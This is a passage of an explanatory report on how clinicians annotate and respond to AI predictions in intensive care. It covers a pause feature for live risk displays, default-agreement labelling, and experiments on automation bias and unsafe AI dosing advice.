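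| Time | Without a pause | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10:40:00 | Clinician corrects the newest point and starts typing | Clinician corrects the newest point and starts typing |
| 10:40:30 | New point arrives; the corrected point locks | Corrected point stays open; screen is 30 seconds old |
| 10:41:00 | Second new point; the first locks as an agreement | Screen is 60 seconds old |
| 10:41:30 | Third new point; the second locks as an agreement | Screen is 90 seconds old |

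Without a pause, the corrected point is now fourth from the right, and the clinician can no longer change it to "medium" if writing has persuaded them that "medium" would have been fairer. Worse, each new point starts at the model's prediction and counts as agreement unless the clinician moves it. While the clinician was explaining why "high" was wrong, the software recorded two agreements with "high", and it will record a third unless they correct the latest point within 30 seconds, so it would look to a data scientist as if the clinician had disagreed once and then changed their mind.

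The pause prevents this while it lasts, because RiskFix stores the clinician's assessment only when it fetches the next prediction. The pause also keeps the number that prompted the comment in view, which should help a clinician who has to look away, and it stops later scores from influencing the explanation. If the next three points had fallen to low, the clinician might have written with more confidence than they felt at 10:40, and the comment would no longer record what an expert thought at that moment.

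Even with the pause, the software should store each comment with the time of the prediction it concerns. RiskFix sends a comment to the database when the clinician submits it, here at 10:41:30. If the software records only that time, a data scientist who matches comments to predictions by timestamp will pair this one with a score the clinician never saw.

By the time the clinician finishes the comment, the newest data on the paused screen are about 95 seconds old, assuming the median delay that the Toronto researchers measured. They are more than two and a half minutes old if the delay is as long as in the slowest tenth of the researchers' test.

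### What a pause needs to be safe

A paused chart looks much like the chart of a stable patient because neither moves. A colleague who walks up to the bed has no reason to suspect that the line stopped two minutes ago, so the pause has to be obvious. For example, the chart could turn grey with the word "paused" across it. A label in Morgenshtern and colleagues' published screenshot marks the pause as part of the screen, which suggests that clinicians can see it, but the paper does not describe what it looks like. The pause should also affect only the screen of the person writing.

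The screen also needs to show the age of the data, but such a label can mislead, as it has in aviation. Pilots can receive weather radar images in the cockpit, labelled with their age. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes a crash that killed a pilot and four passengers. The last three images the pilot received should have shown an age of one minute, but the weather in them was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. According to ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar*, the indicator showed when a computer had assembled the image, not when the weather was recorded. A risk display would repeat the error if it counted from when the model computed the score. It should count from the latest measurement and flag any important input that is much older, such as a blood pressure reading from half an hour ago.

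Clinicians may also leave a comment unfinished. When nurses in the eye-tracking study forgot a task and later returned to it, they took about ten minutes on average to return. A RiskFix chart paused for that long would miss 20 updates, twice the number of points it holds. The pause therefore needs a time limit, like the audio pause on a bedside monitor. Restarting the countdown at each keystroke would avoid cutting off a slow writer, and an overall limit of perhaps three minutes would end the pause for someone who types only a word now and then. When time runs out, the chart should start moving again, but the draft and the score it concerns should stay on the screen.

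The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, requires pages to let users pause, stop or hide information that updates automatically, or control how often it updates. The rule is mainly meant to help people who read slowly or are distracted by moving content. A pause that ends by itself does not qualify, because W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.2 Pause, Stop, Hide (Level A)* defines "paused" as stopped until the user asks to resume. A pause that lasts only while the user stays in a particular part of the page, which may be how RiskFix's works, does not qualify either. A hospital could comply by letting clinicians choose the refresh interval instead. It could also argue that live updating is essential to a risk display, since the rule exempts essential updates, but it would have to show that no compliant design could do the same job.

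If the child's risk rises sharply while the clinician is writing a comment, the interface should tell them at once. The bedside monitor still sounds its own alarms during a pause, but the model is meant to catch what they miss. A short message above the comment, such as "Risk high since 10:41", would warn the clinician without replacing the score they are writing about. The trigger has to be strict. Three new points arrive during a 90-second comment, and if a score near the boundary has an even chance of being medium or high at each one, a message triggered by any high point would appear in seven out of eight such comments (1 − 0.5³). Requiring two high points in a row, or a large rise in the unrounded score, would make the message rarer. The software should record when the message appeared, because anything the clinician writes afterwards is no longer independent of the newer predictions.

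Finally, the display has to catch up when the clinician finishes writing. W3C distinguishes between resuming where the user left off, which suits reading, and jumping to the present, which suits live information because old data would mislead. A risk chart shows live information, so it should jump to the present. But a jump alone might hide a spike that came and went while the clinician was writing.

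St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, tested several ways of catching up after an interruption. They had 35 people watch about 50 aircraft in a naval simulation and report significant changes, such as a plane suddenly turning towards the ship. The screen went blank several times for 30 or 120 seconds while the aircraft kept moving. Some participants had no help afterwards. Others could replay the gap at 20 times normal speed, or use an automatic list of what had changed.

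| Help after the gap | Average time to report a change that happened during it |
|---|---|
| None | 23 seconds |
| Fast replay | 32 seconds |
| List of changes | 10 seconds |

People with the list missed no changes. Those with the plain replay did worse than those with no help, yet they used it about 30 times in each 15-minute session. A replay appeals to people because it looks like the real events, but they still have to spot the changes themselves.

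A single patient's risk line is far simpler than a display of many aircraft, and a clinician may take in three missed points at a glance. Hodgetts (2015) also warns that such a change list could help in one respect and harm in another. For one bed, jumping to the present, filling in the missed points and shading that stretch would probably be enough. A list would be more useful on a screen that covers a whole unit. The software should mark the missed points as "not reviewed", or the false agreements it had avoided will enter the record when the pause ends.

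Morgenshtern and colleagues do not describe a time limit for the pause, a label for the age of the data, an urgent override or a way of catching up. The only pause setting in their installation instructions turns it on or off. Another setting starts the chart a chosen time before the present, which would make the displayed data even older. RiskFix does have a sound basis for adding the missing safeguards, because the model writes every prediction, with its time, to a separate database as soon as it is ready. A pause therefore need not lose any predictions.

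### When silence counts as agreement

RiskFix spares clinicians a response every 30 seconds by storing any prediction they do not move as an agreement, even if nobody looked at it. The effect on the statistics can be large. If clinicians look at a share v of the predictions and reject a share d of those they look at, the database will show an agreement rate of

1 − v × d.

Suppose the display runs for a 12-hour shift and produces 1,440 predictions. A nurse considers 50 of them and rejects 10. The nurse disagreed with a fifth of the predictions they considered, but the database shows 99.3 per cent agreement. If the model were worse and the nurse rejected all 50, recorded agreement would still be 96.5 per cent.

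The default would do much more damage on a display that hangs beside the bed all day than in a trial where an evaluator scans a code at the bed, looks at the chart for a few minutes and leaves. Even in a four-minute visit, though, the software would store about eight assessments, of which the evaluator may have considered two. The extra labels inflate agreement, and they are not independent, because the same person gave them about the same child within minutes.

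Designers could remove most of the ambiguity while keeping effort low by storing "not reviewed" unless the clinician responds. One tap on the newest point would mean "I looked and I agree". Some clinicians would tap without thinking, but the data scientist could at least distinguish an active response from nobody being there. The software could also prompt clinicians to tap a few randomly chosen points per shift, including low ones, and estimate the model's performance from those alone.

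### The evidence and a possible experiment

Morgenshtern and colleagues tried RiskFix with six clinicians from outside the research team. They worked through several scenarios in a simulated intensive care room, with a mannequin whose condition and vital signs changed. The researchers chose risk scores that fitted the mannequin's condition only some of the time, so that everyone had a chance to agree and disagree with them. They then held a focus group and refined the package in response.

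The paper reports no times, error rates or workload scores, and does not compare RiskFix with and without the pause. It describes the package as it stood after the changes, so it is unclear whether the six clinicians used the pause. Trials this small can find common annoyances but can easily miss a hazard. If a stale screen would mislead one clinician in ten, the chance that it misleads none of six is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent.

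The case for pausing therefore relies on inference from research on interruptions and anchoring. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has measured whether the pause prevents mistakes or how often it delays clinicians in noticing a real deterioration.

An experiment could settle much of this in a simulation room. Clinicians would use three versions of the screen, in random order:

- a live chart that keeps moving during a comment;
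- a live chart with the score under discussion pinned beside the comment box;
- a paused chart with the safeguards described above.

The pinned version would keep comments matched to their scores without hiding anything. Hospitals would have little reason to freeze the display if pinning worked as well as pausing. If pausing worked better, that would suggest that newer scores distract or bias people while they write.

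Because the researchers would script each scenario, they would know which predictions were wrong. In some scenarios, nothing would change while the clinician wrote a comment. In others, the score would move to a different category for no good reason, or the mannequin would begin to deteriorate. An alarm at the next bed would sometimes force the clinician to leave the comment half finished. Raters who did not know which screen the clinician had used would judge whether each comment fitted the score it was attached to. The researchers would also record how often clinicians accepted wrong predictions and rejected correct ones, and how soon they noticed the deterioration.

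Such a study need not be large. Suppose 20 per cent of comments on the live chart are paired with the wrong score, and the pause halves that share. Researchers would need about 200 comments per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, or 25 clinicians writing eight comments on each of the three screens. At 90 seconds a comment, that is 36 minutes of writing per person. The number of comments needed would be somewhat higher in practice, because comments by the same clinician tend to be similar. The researchers should decide beforehand how much delay in noticing a deterioration they would tolerate, since more accurate labels would not justify a half-minute delay in an emergency.

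### Annotating after the event

Clinicians would not need to pause the prediction stream if they could label patient data a week later at a desk. Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues in Bristol have tried this with intensive care records. For *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care*, they gave seven doctors, six of them junior, printed tables of data from five completed stays. In a 45-minute workshop, the doctors marked the periods when staff were weaning each patient off the ventilator, which means reducing its support with the aim of removing the breathing tube.

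The doctors looked through the data from the patient's whole stay, marked a period, went back over the data with the mark in place, and often adjusted the mark. Some looked for the end of weaning first and worked backwards. Many wrote down a reason or underlined the values that had convinced them.

From this, Wac and colleagues derived 11 requirements for annotation software. Five concern single stays: moving freely through the data, marking the start and end in any order, adjusting labels afterwards, adding reasons and a level of confidence, and moving smoothly to the next patient. Three cover using rules to label a whole dataset at once. Two fit the work around clinical shifts by letting staff annotate remotely when they choose and get results quickly. The last is a flexible way to divide patients among annotators, with a record of who made each label.

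Several of these are the reverse of what RiskFix does, which is to lock old points and hide new ones. The Bristol doctors needed to see everything and revise freely because they were labelling when weaning began. Weaning leaves a trace in the ventilator settings, and knowing how the stay ended helps a doctor find its start. RiskFix records judgements of how likely a child is to deteriorate, and a judgement made for 10:40 loses its value once the annotator knows what happened at 11:00.

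Clinicians' time is still scarce when they annotate later, as Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found when they tested their software for *Evaluation of a Data Annotation Platform for Large, Time-Series Datasets*. Their first email to staff produced six consent forms, one account and no annotations. After reminders, workshops and help from a colleague on the unit, 28 people had agreed to take part in one or both stages, and 20 of them did some work.

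In the first stage, 12 people had 28 days to label up to 40 stays each. They completed 47 in total, less than a tenth of the maximum, and made 118 annotations. On average, two people who had labelled the same stay disagreed on 15.9 per cent of its hours. In the second stage, nine people wrote rules instead, such as a condition on the ventilator's mode, and the software applied them to the whole dataset of nearly two million hours. They produced 65 sets of rules. The software took 80 seconds on average to apply each set, but disagreement rose to 33.8 per cent. Since nobody knew the right answers, the disagreement figures measure consistency, not accuracy.

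Pooling opinions helped, as the majority label from nine people who had labelled the same stay by hand differed from the majority label of the nine final rule sets in only about 5 per cent of hours. A live display usually has the opinion of only one clinician at the bedside, with no way of telling whether a colleague would have disagreed. However, participants in Bristol complained that they could not see clinical notes, the reason for admission or medication records, and a bedside nurse would know much of this information.

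A hospital could combine the two methods by replaying a patient's record only up to 10:40 and asking several clinicians for their estimates. They would not know what happened next and would have no syringe to change, and their answers would show how much experts differ on the same data. They could not see the child, so the bedside comment might explain why their estimates differed from the one recorded at the bed.

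## Wrong advice on paper cases: experiments on automation bias

RiskFix and the Toronto protocol both depend on clinicians noticing when a prediction is wrong. Experiments with written cases test how often they do. The researchers know each patient's diagnosis, can often choose which advice is wrong, and can show the same patients to hundreds of people. Wrong advice lowers accuracy in most of these experiments, sometimes drastically. It is less clear whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.

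### A biased model with a heat map

In the largest test of explanations in hospital medicine, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine vignettes describing patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The vignettes included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, according to The Hospitalist. For each patient, the clinicians assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately.

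The first two vignettes had no model predictions, the next six included them, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary, notes that the researchers used deliberately biased models for three of the six. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see each prediction with a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. The other 231 saw only the prediction.

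Without a model, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time.

| Model | Change without heat map | Change with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | about −9 points |

Each clinician made nine judgements with a biased model, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per person. On these figures, if a model without heat maps were biased for one patient in five, clinicians would lose about as much accuracy on that patient as they gained on the other four.

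Some of the heat maps showed the model's flaw, but clinicians still followed the model. Malcom and Smith's article from the researchers' university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes maps that highlighted low bone density, a sign of age that has no bearing on pneumonia. According to Healthcare Dive, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both comparisons favoured the heat maps, so a small benefit remains possible, but the observed gain is only a fifth of the harm.

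Only the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps was randomised. Everyone saw the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the other differences.

### Experience and misleading suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues, also in 2023, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

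| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are very large, but they combine the help readers got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they do not show how much worse readers did with wrong advice than with no advice. Over all 40 mammograms, the figures work out at roughly 62 per cent correct for the inexperienced readers and 71 per cent for the very experienced. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent.

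The technology in both 2023 experiments is now dated, but newer studies have found the same weakness. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, providing the unaided comparison that the mammogram figures lack. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only about three readers, so one unusually trusting person could change the pattern.

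*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study from October 2026, found a similar divide among trainees. Misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant breast cases, but the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. Experience in the task itself seems to protect people, probably because it gives them an opinion of their own to compare with the advice.

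These are mostly errors of commission. Taib and colleagues (2026) tested errors of omission in an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Sánchez reports that on cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. In a prediction stream, the equivalent of a missed cancer is a low score for a child who is getting worse. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but a drop this large from the mere absence of a mark is worrying.

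### Wrong advice from language models

Language models can argue for a diagnosis in fluent prose, which may make their mistakes more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

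Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those whose recommendations included planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over six cases, and both groups received the same advice in three of them. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three, they lowered them by about 28 points in those cases.

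The trial shows that trained physicians can still make mistakes, but since every participant had taken the course, it can't show whether training helps. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did not alter the model's mistakes. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw the model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

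In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who were already inclined to switch may have judged the sources more generously. Trusting the citations was still reasonable as a rule, because the model was right on 93 per cent of questions where most raters found a supportive citation, compared with 66 per cent of the others.

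### Cases where an explanation or a warning helped

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone. The short answer added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

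Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30 per cent of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, 25 to 31 per cent when it came as a short answer, and 63 to 80 per cent when it was at the top of a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list, not with the short answer.

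Step-by-step reasoning probably had an advantage over the short answer because of the correct diagnoses. The model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a short answer, and radiologists followed its correct answers at least as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy, but it had no significant benefit in cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong.

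Warning clinicians about a particular case may help them more than giving reasons for the answer. Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the North American society of radiologists. Qazi's group tested a similar idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, this half saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, both based on the average verdict of three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

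This is evidence that an interface can reduce the harm from wrong advice. The interface may not work as well outside the experiment, because the experimenters planted the errors and nothing caused other models to make the same ones. In a hospital, several models may make the same mistake for the same reason. For example, if a loose sensor sends false readings, a second risk model that uses them may agree with the first and turn the light green.

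Experienced doctors may also resist a bad explanation without help. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of a 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues with nearly 800 people, reports that primary care physicians judged skin conditions about as accurately when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21 per cent, and medical students deferred to the AI more than experienced doctors did. Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, which supports the order the Toronto researchers chose.

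Many favourable results come from studies that did not test wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so an explanation that simply made people more likely to follow the advice would have improved accuracy.

### Why an explanation can fail

The step-by-step explanations in Spitzer's experiment averaged 189 words, which would take about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The radiologists in that experiment had no time limit, but RiskFix adds a new point every 30 seconds, so a nurse who read such an explanation for one prediction would finish after the next had arrived.

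An explanation can also be plausible when the answer is wrong. A language model generates reasoning that fits its diagnosis. In Spitzer's step-by-step condition, every wrong diagnosis came with a wrong explanation, so radiologists could not count on sound reasoning to expose a wrong diagnosis. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation will lead clinicians to trust wrong advice.

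Heat maps have a different weakness, which is that they show where in an image a model found something but not what it found. A bright patch over the lower lung fits both pneumonia and fluid from heart failure. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map could be due to chance.

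Most importantly at the bedside, an explanation rarely includes the fact a clinician needs to judge whether the prediction is right. Suppose a child's risk score jumps and the screen lists falling oxygen as the main reason. That may accurately describe how the model produced the score, but the nurse needs to know whether the child's oxygen is really falling or the sensor clip has slipped off a finger, and the model has only the clip's reading. The explanation still helps if it prompts the nurse to check the clip.

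Sánchez suggests this may be why AI has done better at marking suspicious spots on images than at supporting open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a whole diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. The idea is untested. If it is right, a risk display should favour short explanations that name something the clinician can check quickly, such as a reading, its time and its signal quality.

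### What written cases leave out

The clinicians in these experiments had no patient to examine. At the bedside, a nurse can feel whether a hand is cold or replace a sensor to get information that neither the model nor a vignette contains. This should make some wrong predictions easier to catch. It may also make true warnings easier to dismiss, because a child can look well shortly before getting worse.

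The clinicians in these experiments also could not talk to colleagues. Jabbour's imaginary consultant gave an opinion, but the clinician could not question it. Real colleagues might catch an error or pass it on. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

Qazi's physicians also had no competing tasks, such as answering alarms or changing a syringe. They had an average of 12 and a half minutes per case, and the cases did not develop while they thought. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used static written cases or structured tasks. Some studies have moved closer to practice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*,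 for example, used a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin and a person acting as a nurse.

Finally, most of these experimenters set the rate of wrong advice themselves, which makes the total harm hard to carry over to a hospital. The share of all cases in which advice turns a right answer into a wrong one is

w × r × g,

where w is the share of advice that is wrong, r is the share of those cases that clinicians would get right alone, and g is the share of those right answers that they give up. Take r as 80 per cent and g as 35 per cent, about the rate in Chanda's study. If half of the advice is wrong, clinicians make 14 harmful changes per 100 cases. If 2.3 per cent is wrong, they make fewer than one.

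The lower figure is the error rate in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93. Only 12 of those 93 were changes from right to wrong, which would suggest automation bias. In the other 81, the pathologists had also been wrong without AI. They can therefore have been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, and they gave up at least 31 per cent of those right answers (12 of 39). These pathologists were not obviously harder to mislead than Chanda's physicians. The AI misled them less often mainly because it was seldom wrong, and because they had often been wrong in the same cases without it.

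A deterioration model's error rate also depends on what it predicts. In the earlier example of 1,000 assessments, most alerts were false, while fewer than two of the 942 assessments without an alert were wrong. Experiments in which a third or a half of the advice is wrong match neither error rate. Testing whether clinicians catch wrong low scores when these errors occur at their natural rate would be slow, because a clinician would have to review more than 600 low scores, on average, to see one that was wrong.

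## Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care room

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a simulated room to test whether intensive care physicians would stop an AI from giving a patient a dangerous dose, and most would have. It is less clear why they did so much better than most readers of written cases.

### Six patients and an invented AI

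Thirty-eight physicians took part in the experiment in a simulation suite at Imperial College London, and 21 of them had at least five years' experience of intensive care. Each saw six patients with sepsis, one after another, as if on a ward round. The patient was a mannequin that the physician could examine, with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note beside it. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave standard answers to questions.

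Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that organs fail. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, while too much can overload the body with fluid or cause bleeding and strokes. Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient, and the physicians' first choices varied widely.

After assessing the patient, the physician chose a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). A large screen then showed the AI's doses, with four explanations. The physician chose both doses again and could again ask for help. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically, to distinguish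 doses the physician considered dangerous from those they just wouldn't have chosen.

The researchers invented all the recommendations instead of using a real AI. Each physician received six, two of them unsafe, which gave 76 unsafe recommendations in 228 trials. The first was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the tool. One unsafe recommendation was to steeply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the researchers' safety labels 93 per cent of the time.

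The labels build on *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which defined four kinds of hazardous dosing. One is giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure. Another is giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient whose average arterial pressure is below 55 mm Hg. A dose can meet a definition of "unsafe" and still be common in practice. In the American hospital records the team analysed, clinicians had given no vasopressor and almost no fluid at 54 per cent of the time points with such low pressure, possibly because they tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

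### What the physicians stopped

The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29 per cent of the safe ones (about 44 of 152).

The paper's abstract instead compares 92 per cent with 29 per cent, which is misleading because only the first figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the unsafe dose themselves. They were included on the assumption that the senior doctor would probably have rejected the dose. Physicians asked for help after 36 per cent of the safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe advice must lie between 36 and 65 per cent, depending on how often those physicians also stopped the advice.

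Unsafe advice prompted only some of the requests for help. Physicians asked for a senior opinion in 40 per cent of trials before seeing the AI's doses and in 57 per cent after unsafe advice. Some of the physicians who stopped the unsafe advice or asked for help, as happened in 92 per cent of cases, would therefore have asked anyway. For about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations, physicians did neither.

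Stopping 29 per cent of safe advice also has a cost. Suppose a real system gave unsafe advice once in 100 recommendations and physicians behaved as they did here. They would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one they caught:

(0.29 × 99) / (0.83 × 1) ≈ 35.

Monitor alarms have the same problem with rare events, except that here the physician is the detector. Some of these stops may have been reasonable, since experts disagree about the right dose. But if a model's safe advice were better than usual care, stopping it so often would lose much of the benefit.

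### How far the doses moved

A physician can refuse the AI's dose and still be influenced by it. In 105 of the 228 trials (46 per cent), physicians changed at least one of their own doses after seeing the advice. Festor and colleagues measured the influence with a standard formula:

advice taken = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a physician first chooses 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram of body weight per minute, the AI recommends 0.30, and the physician settles on 0.15. The result is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so the physician moved a quarter of the way to the AI's dose. A physician who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1.

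*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners estimating cancer risk scored about 0.54 with an AI. Whether either figure is good or bad depends on the advice. Moving a quarter of the way may be too little if the advice is excellent, and far too much if the advice would kill the patient.

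The formula is also unreliable when the advice is close to the physician's first choice. If the two are equal, it divides by zero. If the physician starts at 0.10, the AI recommends 0.11 and the physician chooses 0.15, the score is 5. A physician who moves from 0.10 down to 0.05 after the AI recommends 0.30 scores −0.25. Researchers often cut such values off at 0 and 1, which hides the people who moved away from the advice. Another version divides the size of the physician's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. This score always stays between 0 and 1, but it gives the physician who went down to 0.05 a score of 0.17, as if they had partly followed the AI.

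The measure would be even cruder in the Toronto trial, where evaluators choose between three risk categories. An evaluator who moves from "low" to "medium" after seeing a prediction of "high" scores 0.5. If the evaluator's first choice and the model's prediction are both "low", as they probably will be for most stable children, no score can be calculated.

At Imperial, the score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, which is surprising because physicians stopped the two at very different rates. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, the companion paper on 19 of the same physicians, reports how far their final doses were from the AI's. Combining these distances with the average changes for all 38 physicians gives a rough idea of what happened.

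| Drug and advice | Average change in dose | Distance left to the AI's dose | Rough share of the way moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, safe | 80 ml/h | 171 ml/h | 32% |
| Fluid, unsafe | 40 ml/h | 155 ml/h | 21% |
| Noradrenaline, safe | 0.01 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Noradrenaline, unsafe | 0.08 | 0.30 | 21% |

The last column assumes that every change was towards the AI's dose, and it mixes two groups of physicians, so small differences in it are not meaningful. But it suggests that physicians moved about a fifth of the way towards the AI's noradrenaline dose whether it was safe or not. The unsafe doses were much further from the physicians' first doses, so this was a large change. It averaged 0.08, twice the typical gap between one physician's first dose and the group's average. Some physicians may therefore have blocked a dangerous dose and then prescribed a milder version of it.

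Two things make this less alarming. In at least one scenario, the physicians who moved furthest towards the unsafe dose tended to be those who had asked for senior help. Also, nobody chose doses twice without seeing advice in between, so the physicians may have made some of the changes anyway.

Moving part of the way towards the advice can even improve a decision. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians written sepsis cases chosen for their difficulty, with advice from a real model that often did badly on such cases. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options, as rated by five experts, in 56 per cent of decisions. They would have done so in 32 per cent if they had always copied the model. When the advice was poor,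 they often chose a similar plan, for example keeping the model's fluid dose but changing the vasopressor. These similar plans were far more likely to be among the best than less similar ones.

Sivaraman and colleagues think the advice made physicians reconsider the case. One participant reported spending longer on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." But physicians without advice chose a best option 47 per cent of the time, and the difference between them and physicians who received a recommendation could be due to chance. The experiment provides stronger evidence that physicians can correct bad advice than that they benefit from receiving it.

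### The nurse and the senior colleague

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the person playing the nurse then challenged the decision, making up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept their decision. The other two, both junior, had stopped the unsafe advice but then agreed to let it through.

Two out of 38 is 5 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could be from about 1 to 18 per cent. A researcher with a script may also be less persuasive than a nurse whom a junior doctor has relied on for months. Festor and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a short briefing on the tool's benefits, its limits and the legal position might have protected the two who gave in, because the nurse's arguments touched on these points.

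On a real unit, the nurse may well be the one who spots the mistake. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) showed staff from three London hospitals a real patient's data and advice from the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of the same two drugs. A junior nurse objected to the extra fluid because it might overload the patient. Doctors said they would want a colleague's confirmation if the AI disagreed with them.

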